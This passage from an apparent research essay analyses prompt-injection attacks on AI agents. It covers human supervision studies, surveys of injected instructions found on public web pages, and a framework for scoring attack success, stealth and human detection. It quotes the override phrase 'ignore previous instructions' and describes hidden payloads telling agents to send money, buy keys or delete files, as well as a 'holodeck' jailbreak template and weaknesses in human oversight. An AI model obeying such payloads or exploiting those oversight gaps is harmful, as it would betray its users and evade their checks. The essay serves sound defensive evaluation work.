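Agents often avoided tricks they hadn't recognised. All six resisted false urgency, shaming and claims of popularity, yet none explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 tricks. GPT-4o got past an emotional sales pitch by picking the first item with a reasonable price. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek, however, both noticed a pre-ticked consent box for data sharing and left it ticked. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the tricks and stopping to ask the user at the other five.

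In the second phase, 22 participants each did eight errands alone and eight while supervising Operator. The supervised errands used recordings, and participants could pause the video, let it continue (counted as approval), or skip the task (counted as disagreement). The table shows how often people avoided each trick and what Operator did by itself in the first phase.

| Dark pattern | Alone | Supervising | Operator by itself |
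|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked consent box (bad default) | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked |
| Confusingly worded consent box (trick question) | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked |
| Data sharing as a condition of subscribing | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked |
| Data-sharing clause deep in the terms (hidden information) | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided |
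| Advertisement disguised as a search result | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
| Emotional language | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Repeated pop-up | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Visual emphasis on the expensive plan | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Claim of scarcity | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Claim of popularity | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided |

On the remaining four patterns (added steps, too many options, urgency and shaming), everyone avoided the trick in both conditions. The paper reports that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks. Its table shows that people did better with supervision in 10 tasks, the same in 4 and worse in 2, so the 14 must include the ties.

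### How much of the gain came from the supervisor

Converting the percentages back into counts shows that people acting alone avoided 127 of 176 harms (72 percent), while people supervising Operator avoided 148 of 176 (84 percent). But the second figure is for a person and Operator together, and Operator was good at avoiding harm on its own.

| | Alone | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven tasks where Operator avoided the trick by itself | 109 of 121 | 119 of 121 |
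| Five tasks where Operator stopped to ask | 18 of 55 | 29 of 55 |

Assuming the recordings matched Operator's behaviour in the first phase, 10 of the 21 additional successes came on tasks where a supervisor only had to let the video play. Overruling Operator could also make things worse. The researchers' notes describe a person who disagreed with the agent and then relied on a popularity claim, which may explain the one failure on that pattern.

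On the other five tasks, the supervisor's decision mattered, and people avoided the harm about half the time. Supervision had some value here, since the four general models had mostly gone ahead on these tasks without asking.

The results for individual patterns are uncertain because each percentage comes from only 10 to 12 people. On the pre-ticked box, 4 of 12 people working alone avoided the harm, compared with 8 of 10 people supervising. If supervision made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, which is unremarkable across 16 patterns. The equivalent figure for the trick question's gap is about 18 percent. The apparent harm from supervision on forced registration is based on 4 of 10 people against 3 of 12.

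Forced registration also shows why a low avoidance rate needn't mean that people missed something. The task was to comment on a video, but a form blocked visitors until they created an account. According to the paper's appendix, the only way to avoid the harm was to abandon the task. The same was true of the data-sharing condition and the hidden clause. One participant remarked that some sites require an account before you can post, which shows that this person had noticed the form and didn't mind it.

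### Stopping an action without seeing the trick

After each task, Tang and colleagues asked participants whether the website had tried to push or trick them into something. Participants answered "no" 66 percent of the time after supervising an agent, compared with 59 percent after working alone, even though they avoided more harm when supervising.

Supervisors watched the agent more than the page. They typically stepped in at the first sign of unexpected behaviour, for example when Operator didn't scroll through the terms and conditions before accepting them. Ending the task then avoided whatever the terms contained, whether or not the person knew what it was. When people avoided a trick alone, the researchers often noted that they had recognised the site's intent to deceive (22 instances). When people avoided a trick while supervising the agent, the researchers noted 17 instances in which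 they hadn't noticed it because of the pace or the limited view, and 9 in which they disagreed with the agent's choice and wanted it corrected.

The gap between 66 and 59 percent is small, about 12 answers out of 176 in each condition. Operator also steered around many of the tricks, which left less to notice. Even without that gap, recognising the trick can't explain the improvement, because avoidance rose by 12 points and noticing didn't rise at all.

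An overseer can therefore stop an attack without seeing the payload. Suppose the choir secretary's agent asks permission to mark the "Hall booking" message as read. If she remembers that she hasn't confirmed the hall, she will say no, even if she has never opened the garden newsletter. Ratings of the payload don't measure whether she would catch the attack, because she judges the action against what she knows of her own affairs.

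Watching the agent can also keep people from seeing a payload they would otherwise notice. Four supervisors said they had looked only at the product Operator selected and overlooked manipulation on the others. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Such supervisors might miss a crude payload in a corner of the page as easily as a polished one.

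### From recordings and dark patterns to real attacks

The recorded sessions resemble ChatGPT's watch mode, which OpenAI requires on certain sites. But the researchers asked people to watch, so the experiment measures c, not w. Participants could also skip a task without consequence, while a real user who stops her agent has to do the errand herself. The repeated question about deception gave them a hint after the first task, and warnings tend to make people catch more. All three probably make supervision look more effective than it would be at home. On the other hand, participants couldn't take the mouse and untick a box, as they could with a live agent.

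Some of the same researchers have since tested live agents in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 people supervised web agents under four oversight arrangements. The arrangement affected how often people faced a problematic action more reliably than whether they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based arrangements, but people's ability to stop the remaining ones did not improve as much. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need a decision.

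People could catch prompt injection more or less often than they catch dark patterns. A dark pattern usually produces a slightly worse version of what the user wanted, such as a subscription with data sharing attached. An injected command may produce something unrelated, such as an email to a stranger, which should look more out of place. But the attacker can choose an action that the agent performs every day. Tang and colleagues used only Operator, so their rates won't carry over to an agent that doesn't stop to ask. The finding that people react to behaviour seems more likely to carry over, since it depends on what the supervisor is looking at rather than the kind of trick on the page.

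### When the agent's behaviour looks normal

If overseers react to surprising behaviour, they should do badly when nothing surprises them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a flaw that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a flaw that the checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

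People easily found the flaws that made a check fail. They left in place 43 of the 71 flaws that made no check fail, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. These flaws were accidental, since nobody had attacked the agent, but an attacker who wanted to slip a weakness into a program would try to make it just as hard to notice.

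Advanced programmers fixed 57.1 percent of the silent flaws and beginners fixed 16.7 percent, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed who would catch a flaw, but time was a better sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A company that only checks whether its overseers are looking at the screen will learn little about whether they would catch an attack.

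People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Agents that mostly work well produce long runs of correct tasks, so an attack will usually come long after the last visible failure.

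## What real attackers do about human readers

Researchers wrote or selected the attacks in nearly all of these experiments, so the results can't show how much real attackers take human readers into account. Public web pages offer some evidence, because anyone can search them for instructions aimed at AI systems and check whether a visitor would see those instructions.

### Fifteen thousand instructions

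For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, first released in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". The pages came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two search services for internet-connected servers supplied more, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 websites.

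The table groups these instructions by their apparent aim. Some had more than one aim and appear in more than one row.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
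| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Calling everyone who wrote these instructions an attacker would be misleading, because site operators had placed about 78 percent of them on their own sites. Even the disruption in the first row looks partly defensive. A site owner who tells visiting software to output random numbers may just want it to leave, and at least 1,617 of those 1,864 websites also carried a protective instruction.

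Only 1.4 percent of the instructions were in comments and other user posts, which are what the attacker in WASP uses. Most of the people who wrote the instructions therefore had no moderator to get past.

### Hidden from people or addressed to machines

Khodayari and colleagues report that human visitors couldn't see 87 percent of the instructions. Most of these are only weak evidence that whoever wrote them wanted to keep visitors from noticing, or to keep the page pleasant to use. About 70 percent of all the instructions were in places browsers never display, such as the technical information a server sends before the page itself. Many were in a field named "X-AI". Someone who uses such a field may simply be putting the message where software will look, much as site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone.

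The instructions in the body of a page are better evidence, because the people who wrote them could have left them visible. When the researchers loaded these pages in January 2026, they could still find 2,939 of the instructions, and 2,703 of those (92 percent) were hidden. The true share may be a little lower. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend, and grey text just under that limit is still readable. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window, which may include text that a visitor could scroll to. But many instructions met several of the criteria for hidden text, so the people who wrote them probably meant to hide most of them.

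When the people who wrote these instructions worried about human readers at all, they mostly hid the text and didn't try to disguise it as something else. The most common instruction, which appeared 3,504 times, told the AI to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. A panel would presumably score it very low for realism, but its writers had no reason to care, because visitors would never read it.

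Hiding text from people can also make a model less likely to obey it. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions. The models followed the instruction 3.9 percent of the time when they received only the extracted text, and 1.1 percent of the time when they received the page's code, which shows that the text is hidden. The code was too long for some models to process, but leaving out the failed runs raises the second figure only to about 1.4 percent.

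### What the security companies found

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Its researchers matched common phrases, had Gemini classify the results, and checked the remainder by hand. They found pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and traps for crawlers. They also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were.

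Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten payloads found on web pages. Nine were hidden, including an instruction to agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. The tenth, a command to delete files, was in plain view. Sewani suggests that its author either didn't care whether people saw it or assumed that nobody would read that part of the page. Sewani works for Forcepoint, a security company that sells protection against such pages.

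Sewani takes the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95 percent of the instructions, but they say their data don't show coordination. People copying a well-known phrase would produce the same pattern. Some of Sewani's examples look like jokes or exercises. One asks for a poem about corn, and the payload that requests a secret key mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest.

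*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the strongest evidence that many attackers don't bother to hide their instructions. Visible plain text was the most common delivery method in its data, at 37.8 percent. Khodayari and colleagues found that even in page bodies, only 8 percent of instructions were visible. It is hard to say which figure is more typical, because the two teams drew on different collections of pages and Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages it counted or how it checked what a visitor would see.

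Attackers who leave their text visible aren't always careless, either. In one of Unit 42's examples, a fake betting site describes itself as the official site for India and the only one to trust. Any visitor can read that line, but few would find it odd, since a fake site would make the same claim to people anyway.

### Pages with two audiences

A few of these pages look realistic to people, and these tend to be the ones that also try to get money from people. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. This reverses the usual roles, because the scam targets a person and the AI is supposed to catch it. The hidden text only has to work on the AI reviewer, so only the visible part of the page has to convince buyers. Unit 42 knows of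 no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real review system.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a mid-2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes two more campaigns of this kind. In the first, attackers made a page that looked like documentation for programming software and hid text in it telling agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. Human developers who opened the page saw the same offer, so it had to look genuine to them too. Zscaler built an agent that could make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid.

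The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct AI systems to rank the fake site first. None of the 26 models took the fake for the real site when they could compare the two. Without the real site for comparison, one model was fooled when it saw the fake alongside other sources, and another when it saw the fake alone.

In both campaigns, a rating of the visible page could help predict how many people would fall for it, but not how often agents would obey the hidden text. Yuan and colleagues tested phishing pages made by real attackers. Those attacks also had to work on both a machine and a person, but they relied on the same visible page for both.

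The company reports overlap, so adding up their cases would count some attackers twice. The $5,000 PayPal payload appears in both Sewani's report and Unit 42's. A running-shoe website that Unit 42 described in March is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the fake documentation.

### What the searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They conclude that 99 percent of the instructions they found openly tried to replace the AI's task, and that attackers rarely use subtle persuasion, but their search was bound to find mostly open attempts. Google and Forcepoint searched for similar phrases. All these searches would probably miss the polite email telling the choir secretary's agent that the hall booking is settled, even if somebody published it on a web page.

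Suppose the web contained 1,000 blunt instructions and 1,000 polite ones, and a search caught 90 percent of the blunt ones and 1 percent of the polite ones. It would find 900 blunt and 10 polite, so about 99 percent of its results would be blunt, even though only half of the instructions on the web were. Nobody knows the actual catch rate for polite instructions, because measuring it would require a collection of them found without the search. The researchers acknowledge the problem and call their count a lower bound.

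The results also depend on where researchers look. Common Crawl leaves out private email and most social media, where an attacker is more likely to need a message that a person will accept. A site can also show its payload only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to the archive's crawler. If a forum's moderators delete crude comments within an hour, a later search finds only the surviving ones, which will look better hidden or more plausible as a group than all those the attackers posted.

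Some detections aren't attacks. Unit 42's report opens with a visible instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the report, and a careless search could count that instruction as an injection.

Finding a payload on a page also doesn't show that it ever misled an agent. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent, and those runs involved writing summaries, not taking actions. Zscaler found that the cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, so the payments may not have come from the scam.

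### Why an absurd scam can pay

Attackers who write crude payloads are not necessarily incompetent. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that scammers who target people benefit from sounding implausible. In 51 percent of the emails in one online collection of scams promising a fortune, the scammers claimed that the money came from Nigeria, although many people associate Nigeria with this fraud.

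Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that somebody has to conduct. Most people who reply become suspicious at some point and never pay. If G is the net gain from a person who pays and C is the cost of corresponding with one who doesn't, then

profit = (people who pay × G) − (people who reply but don't pay × C)

An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would later back out. It also loses some people who would have paid, but the scammer can still make more money overall. The table compares two invented emails, with G at $2,000 and C at $20.

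| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who pay | 60 | 40 |
| Gain from those who pay | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of the other replies | $198,800 | $9,200 |
| Profit | −$78,800 | $70,800 |

With these figures, the plausible email would earn $40,000 more than the absurd one if wasted conversations cost nothing. The absurd email is the better choice only if each wasted conversation costs more than about $4.22.

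Herley's argument is theoretical. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails make money. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails and rarely succeed, while a smaller number of better emails earn more.

Follow-up can take a lot of labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes crime syndicates that traffic thousands of people and force them to build emotional intimacy with victims over weeks of messages. *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2023) pointed out that language models could make this much cheaper. If they do, scammers will have less reason to deter sceptical people, and scams aimed at people should become more plausible.

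### No follow-up when the victim is an agent

An agent that obeys the fake documentation page pays the $3 itself. The attacker doesn't have to write to it for weeks, and an agent that refuses costs the attacker little more than serving a web page. C is then close to zero, and Herley says that an attacker in that position has little reason for restraint. His argument therefore can't explain the crude instructions on the web. Whoever wrote them more likely copied a familiar phrase and didn't expect anyone to read it.

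Some attacks on agents do create work later. If an agent sends an attacker passwords, somebody may have to find out which ones are worth using and then move the money. But a crude payload would be a poor way to select which agents are worth this work. A person who believes an absurd email is probably more likely to pay, but an agent that obeys an absurd instruction may not have access to anything valuable. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, small models obeyed most often, at 4.2 percent compared with 0.6 percent for commercial ones, and a company may be less likely to trust a small model with its bank account.

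Sewani suggests that one of the harmless payloads may be a probe to identify vulnerable systems before the attacker uses something more damaging. Such a probe would resemble Herley's first email, since it sorts targets with little effort. Using one would make sense if the attacker had a more effective payload and didn't want to reveal it to systems that would resist. The probe wouldn't have to look absurd to people, though, and an attacker would learn more from one that resembled the real payload.

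A failed attack can also hurt the attacker by drawing attention. Commercial models pointed out the planted instruction in about a quarter of Khodayari and colleagues' runs, and Forcepoint blocks the pages it identifies for all its customers. An attacker who wants to keep using a page therefore has a reason to make the payload less conspicuous, which is the opposite of what Herley's scammers do.

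## How to report realism, stealth and effectiveness together

A blunt attack that most agents obey may be more or less dangerous than a discreet one that few people catch, depending on how likely somebody is to look. Researchers who publish a single ranking of attacks are therefore assuming some likelihood, whether they mean to or not.

Let s be the chance that the agent complies with the payload, q the chance that a person looks in time to stop the harm, and c the chance that this person catches the attack. If these chances are independent, then

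chance of unstopped harm = s × (1 − qc)

The person might be the choir secretary, either opening the garden newsletter before her agent does or seeing the agent's next action on an approval screen. The same formula applies in both cases, though the values of q and c will differ.

### Where the order reverses

In an invented example, agents obey a conspicuous attack 80 percent of the time and a plausible one 40 percent of the time. A person who looks catches the conspicuous attack 90 percent of the time and the plausible one 30 percent of the time.

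| Chance that somebody looks in time (q) | Unstopped harm, conspicuous attack | Unstopped harm, plausible attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 2/3 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The order reverses at q = 2/3, where 0.8(1 − 0.9q) equals 0.4(1 − 0.3q). For some pairs of attacks, the order never reverses. If people caught the conspicuous attack only 60 percent of the time, it would still cause harm in 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 of cases with somebody always looking, compared with 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the other attack, so it would be the more harmful of the two at every q.

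The first row of the table is the ordinary attack success rate, which ignores people. The last row is the success rate with a stealth requirement, which counts only the attacks that a person would miss. Everything in between is a weighted average of the two:

unstopped harm = (1 − q) × success without the requirement + q × success with it

If researchers publish both rates, a company can calculate its own risk using its own value of q. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2.1 percent of attempts. In 0.5 percent of attempts, it took the action and its answer also passed the check. If half of all users read the answer in time and notice whatever the judge flagged, about 1.3 percent of attempts lead to harm that nobody stops.

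The share of successful attacks that stay hidden can't replace these two rates, because a model can have a higher share and still be safer. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite hid a larger share of its harmful actions than Nova 1 Premier did, but its success rate with the stealth requirement was lower. It must therefore also have taken the harmful action less often, which makes it the safer of the two at every q.

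### What a blended score leaves out

Researchers could instead combine compliance and plausibility into one number with fixed weights. MobileProbe does this while searching for payloads, with a weight of 0.7 for how far the agent complied and 0.3 for how plausible two models rated the payload. This is a reasonable way to choose which payload to revise next, and Jin and colleagues report their results separately.

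The same score would mislead as a measure of danger, because no choice of weights ranks the two attacks correctly both for a user who checks everything and for an agent that nobody watches. Suppose plausibility is the chance that a person who looks misses the attack, which is 0.1 for the conspicuous attack and 0.7 for the plausible one. The conspicuous attack then scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, and the plausible one scores 0.49. The score doesn't include q, so the conspicuous attack ranks as more dangerous even for a user who checks everything. If compliance had less than 0.6 of the weight, the plausible attack would rank as more dangerous, even for an agent that nobody watches.

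Adding the scores causes another problem. A flawless payload that no agent ever obeys would still score 0.3, although it does no harm.

### Permanent harm, linked chances and repeated tries

The formula needs a change when a person looks only after the agent has acted, because catching the attack then undoes only part of the harm. If p is the share of the harm that is permanent, the expected harm, as a fraction of the full amount, is

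s × (1 − (1 − p)qc)

In the invented example, the conspicuous attack is again the worse one if more than a third of the harm is permanent, even if someone always reviews the actions afterwards. The original formula still applies when a person approves actions beforehand, because that person can prevent permanent harm too.

Compliance and detection may also be linked. Suppose the plausible attack comes in two equally common versions. Agents obey the first 70 percent of the time, and people catch it 10 percent of the time. Agents obey the second 10 percent of the time, and people catch it 50 percent of the time. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, so the formula gives 0.28 when somebody always looks. The true figure is (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.34, because the version agents obey more often is also the one people miss more often. If the two compliance rates were swapped, the figure would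 be 0.22.

Measuring c on the attacks that the agent obeyed keeps the weighted average of the two success rates correct, as long as the chance that someone looks doesn't depend on the attack. It will depend on the attack if the agent asks for help whenever something seems odd.

Attackers can also repeat an attack. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes five attacks on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude. On average, the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time with one try and 80 percent with 25 tries. Nobody was watching, so the extra tries carried no risk for the attacker.

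Suppose instead that a person may see each payload before the agent does, and blocks the attacker for good if she catches one. An attacker who keeps trying until he succeeds or she blocks him will succeed with probability

s(1 − qc) ÷ (s(1 − qc) + qc)

With q at one half, this gives 0.49 for the conspicuous attack and 0.69 for the plausible one, though the conspicuous attack ranks higher on a single try. With these values of s and c, the plausible attack is more dangerous for any q above zero. The calculation assumes that tries are independent and that the attacker can't simply open another account. Where blocking is that effective, realism matters much more than a single-try test would suggest.

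### Matching the measure to the purpose

A report on a model tested alone should lead with the attack success rate, measured with attackers free to send anything. A realism requirement could remove the attacks that matter most. The most widely successful template in the competition would seem bizarre to anyone who came across it in a product review. It told the agent that it was inside a simulation, or "holodeck", and supplied a fake control panel. Near-copies of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine of the 13 models.

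A stealth requirement also lowers a model's measured attack success rate, because attacks that the model discloses to its user don't count. A model that tells its user what went wrong is better than one that doesn't, but developers should report disclosure separately, because a company may run the model overnight, when nobody will read the message in time.

A company testing a finished product should first report how often attacks cause harm without being stopped. This score should include a stealth requirement, provided that the test matches what users see. If the product asks for approval before sending each email, a test that judges only the final answer will count attacks as successful even when users would have refused to send the email. If users approve nearly every prompt, as Claude Code's users do, a test with attentive volunteers will make the product look safer than it is. A realism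 requirement makes sense only if users see the payload and can remove it, and even then the company needs to know how often they remove it.

Forecasts of real attacks should start from the threat model, including what each try costs the attacker and what a success is worth. Requiring realistic payloads would distort a forecast, because many of the instructions researchers have found on public web pages are crude orders in hidden text. Requiring stealth would leave out quick attacks that do their damage before anyone can react. Forecasts should account for limits on what the attacker knows, though these limits may protect less than hoped. Attacks that CAISI's testers developed for a simulated office workspace also worked in the banking, travel and Slack settings of AgentDojo.

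Forecasters also have to allow for attacks that current tests omit. In a review of 116 papers up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. A document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change what the agent does weeks later in an unrelated task, so a user who carefully checks the agent's work on the day it reads the document would see nothing wrong.

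When researchers compare defences, they need the success rate both with and without the stealth requirement, because some defences prevent harmful actions while others make the agent report them. Suppose an undefended agent takes a harmful action in 40 percent of attacks and never reveals it. One defence prevents half of these actions. Another prevents none but makes the agent report half of them clearly. With the stealth requirement, attacks succeed 20 percent of the time against either defence. Without it, they succeed 20 percent of the time against the first and 40 percent against the second. If nobody reads the reports, the rates without the requirement are the ones that count.

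Comparing defenses only on realistic attacks puts filters that look for telltale phrases at a disadvantage, because they catch blatant attacks well but subtle ones badly. Reporting results separately for each type of payload avoids having to choose whether to require realism.

### What a report should contain

For the choir newsletter, a sound report might say that the attacker can email anyone and knows the title of one message in the inbox, and that the agent obeyed the newsletter in 12 of 20 runs. It might add that the secretary, who reads the agent's summary two hours after it acts and sees no list of actions, missed the attack in 11 of those 12 runs. The report would then give realism ratings for the newsletter, for payloads that failed and for genuine newsletters from garden shops. The genuine newsletters are there for comparison, because a score of 1.4 for the attack means little if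 they score 1.9.

To find out what a user would notice, researchers would have to observe people using the agent. They could give people ordinary work to do with it, plant a few harmful actions among many legitimate ones, and count how many of each kind people stop. Both counts matter because someone who stops half of all actions, harmful or legitimate, isn't recognising attacks and would soon tire of intervening.

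The table compares these items with two recent benchmarks and with CAISI's advice on testing agents.

| Item | Dziemian and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with and without a stealth requirement | Enough to estimate both | Stealth for some tasks only | Not covered |
| Threat model | Stated | Stated | Advises adaptive attacks and repeated tries |
| Who looks, and when | Assumes the user reads the final answer | Assumes the user notices a failed task | Not covered |
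| Ratings of failed payloads | No human ratings | Successful payloads only | Not covered |
| Genuine content as a control for ratings | No human ratings | None described | Not covered |
| Behavioural test of noticing | A model judges the answer | None | Not covered |

Stealth requirements are fairly new. Dziemian and colleagues compared their competition with eight earlier benchmarks for agents, and none required attackers to conceal their attacks.

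CAISI's advice is most useful for measuring effectiveness. Its testers developed new attacks on one random set of user tasks and tested them on another. The new attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the best existing attack. The testers recommend reporting results for each attacker goal as well as the average. Their five goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to running a malicious program, so two agents could have the same average and pose very different risks. Separate results also let readers decide which harms a user could undo.

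Other official guidance doesn't cover these attacks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) explains how to detect and report incidents involving AI agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents. But its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directed, which leaves out the actions of a hijacked agent.

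The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice agreed among official evaluators from several countries and the European Union. It excludes agent tests and adversarial testing, but some of its general advice still applies. It advises evaluators to measure the components of a concept separately, choose statistics that suit their purpose (such as the worst case for a risk assessment), and report uncertainty. The Network also warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. This may help explain why many benchmarks check an agent's actions but few check whether anybody would notice them.

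A confidence interval for an attack's success rate can be too narrow if the attempts aren't independent. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82 percent against agents that call tools, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.68 to 4.96, which is about as narrow as it would be if every attempt were independent. But fifty people made most of the attempts and often reused what had worked, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

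### Using a small human sample to calibrate a model judge

Human studies are slow and expensive, and a developer may release a new model before a study of the old one is finished. This problem is partly solved by the fact that many tests don't need human participants. Researchers testing the model alone can use programs to check what the agent did. They need people when they want to know what an overseer would catch or what a reader would remove.

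Even then, people don't have to judge every case. The Network recommends checking a model judge against human judgments on a representative sample, and suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores everything, people score a random sample, and the researchers correct the judge's average by its average error on the sample:

estimate = judge's rate on the other cases + (people's rate − judge's rate on the sample)

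Suppose researchers have 2,200 replies from agents that have carried out an attack, and want to know how often a user would miss it. People read a random 200 of the replies and miss the attack in 60 percent. The judge predicts that people would miss it in 73 percent of those 200 and in 70 percent of the other 2,000. Its prediction was 13 points too high for the replies that people read, so the researchers lower the 70 percent by the same amount. Their estimate is 70 + (60 − 73), or 57 percent.

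The judge helps more when it agrees with people more often about individual replies. The 200 human answers alone would give a margin of error of about 6.8 points either way. If the judge in this example disagrees with people on 17 percent of the replies, combining its judgments with the human answers cuts the margin only to about 5.8 points. A judge that disagreed on only 5 percent, and erred equally often in each direction, would cut it to about 3.8 points. Reaching that margin with human answers alone would take roughly 650 of them.

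The people in the sample have to do what users do. If the researchers pay them to study each reply for signs of an attack, the corrected judge will predict what careful inspectors notice, and most users don't read that carefully. It would be better to sample people who use the agent for a task and read its reply in the ordinary way. Each answer would cost more, but researchers may be able to afford 200 such answers even if they couldn't afford 2,200.

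Disagreement among raters also complicates realism ratings. The correction can still give a good average for a large set of payloads, since random differences between raters tend to cancel out, but it can't make the judge's score for a single payload trustworthy if people disagree about that payload.

A correction also applies only to the kind of payload in the sample. If an automated search revises payloads until the judge approves them, the researchers will need people to rate a new sample of the revised payloads.
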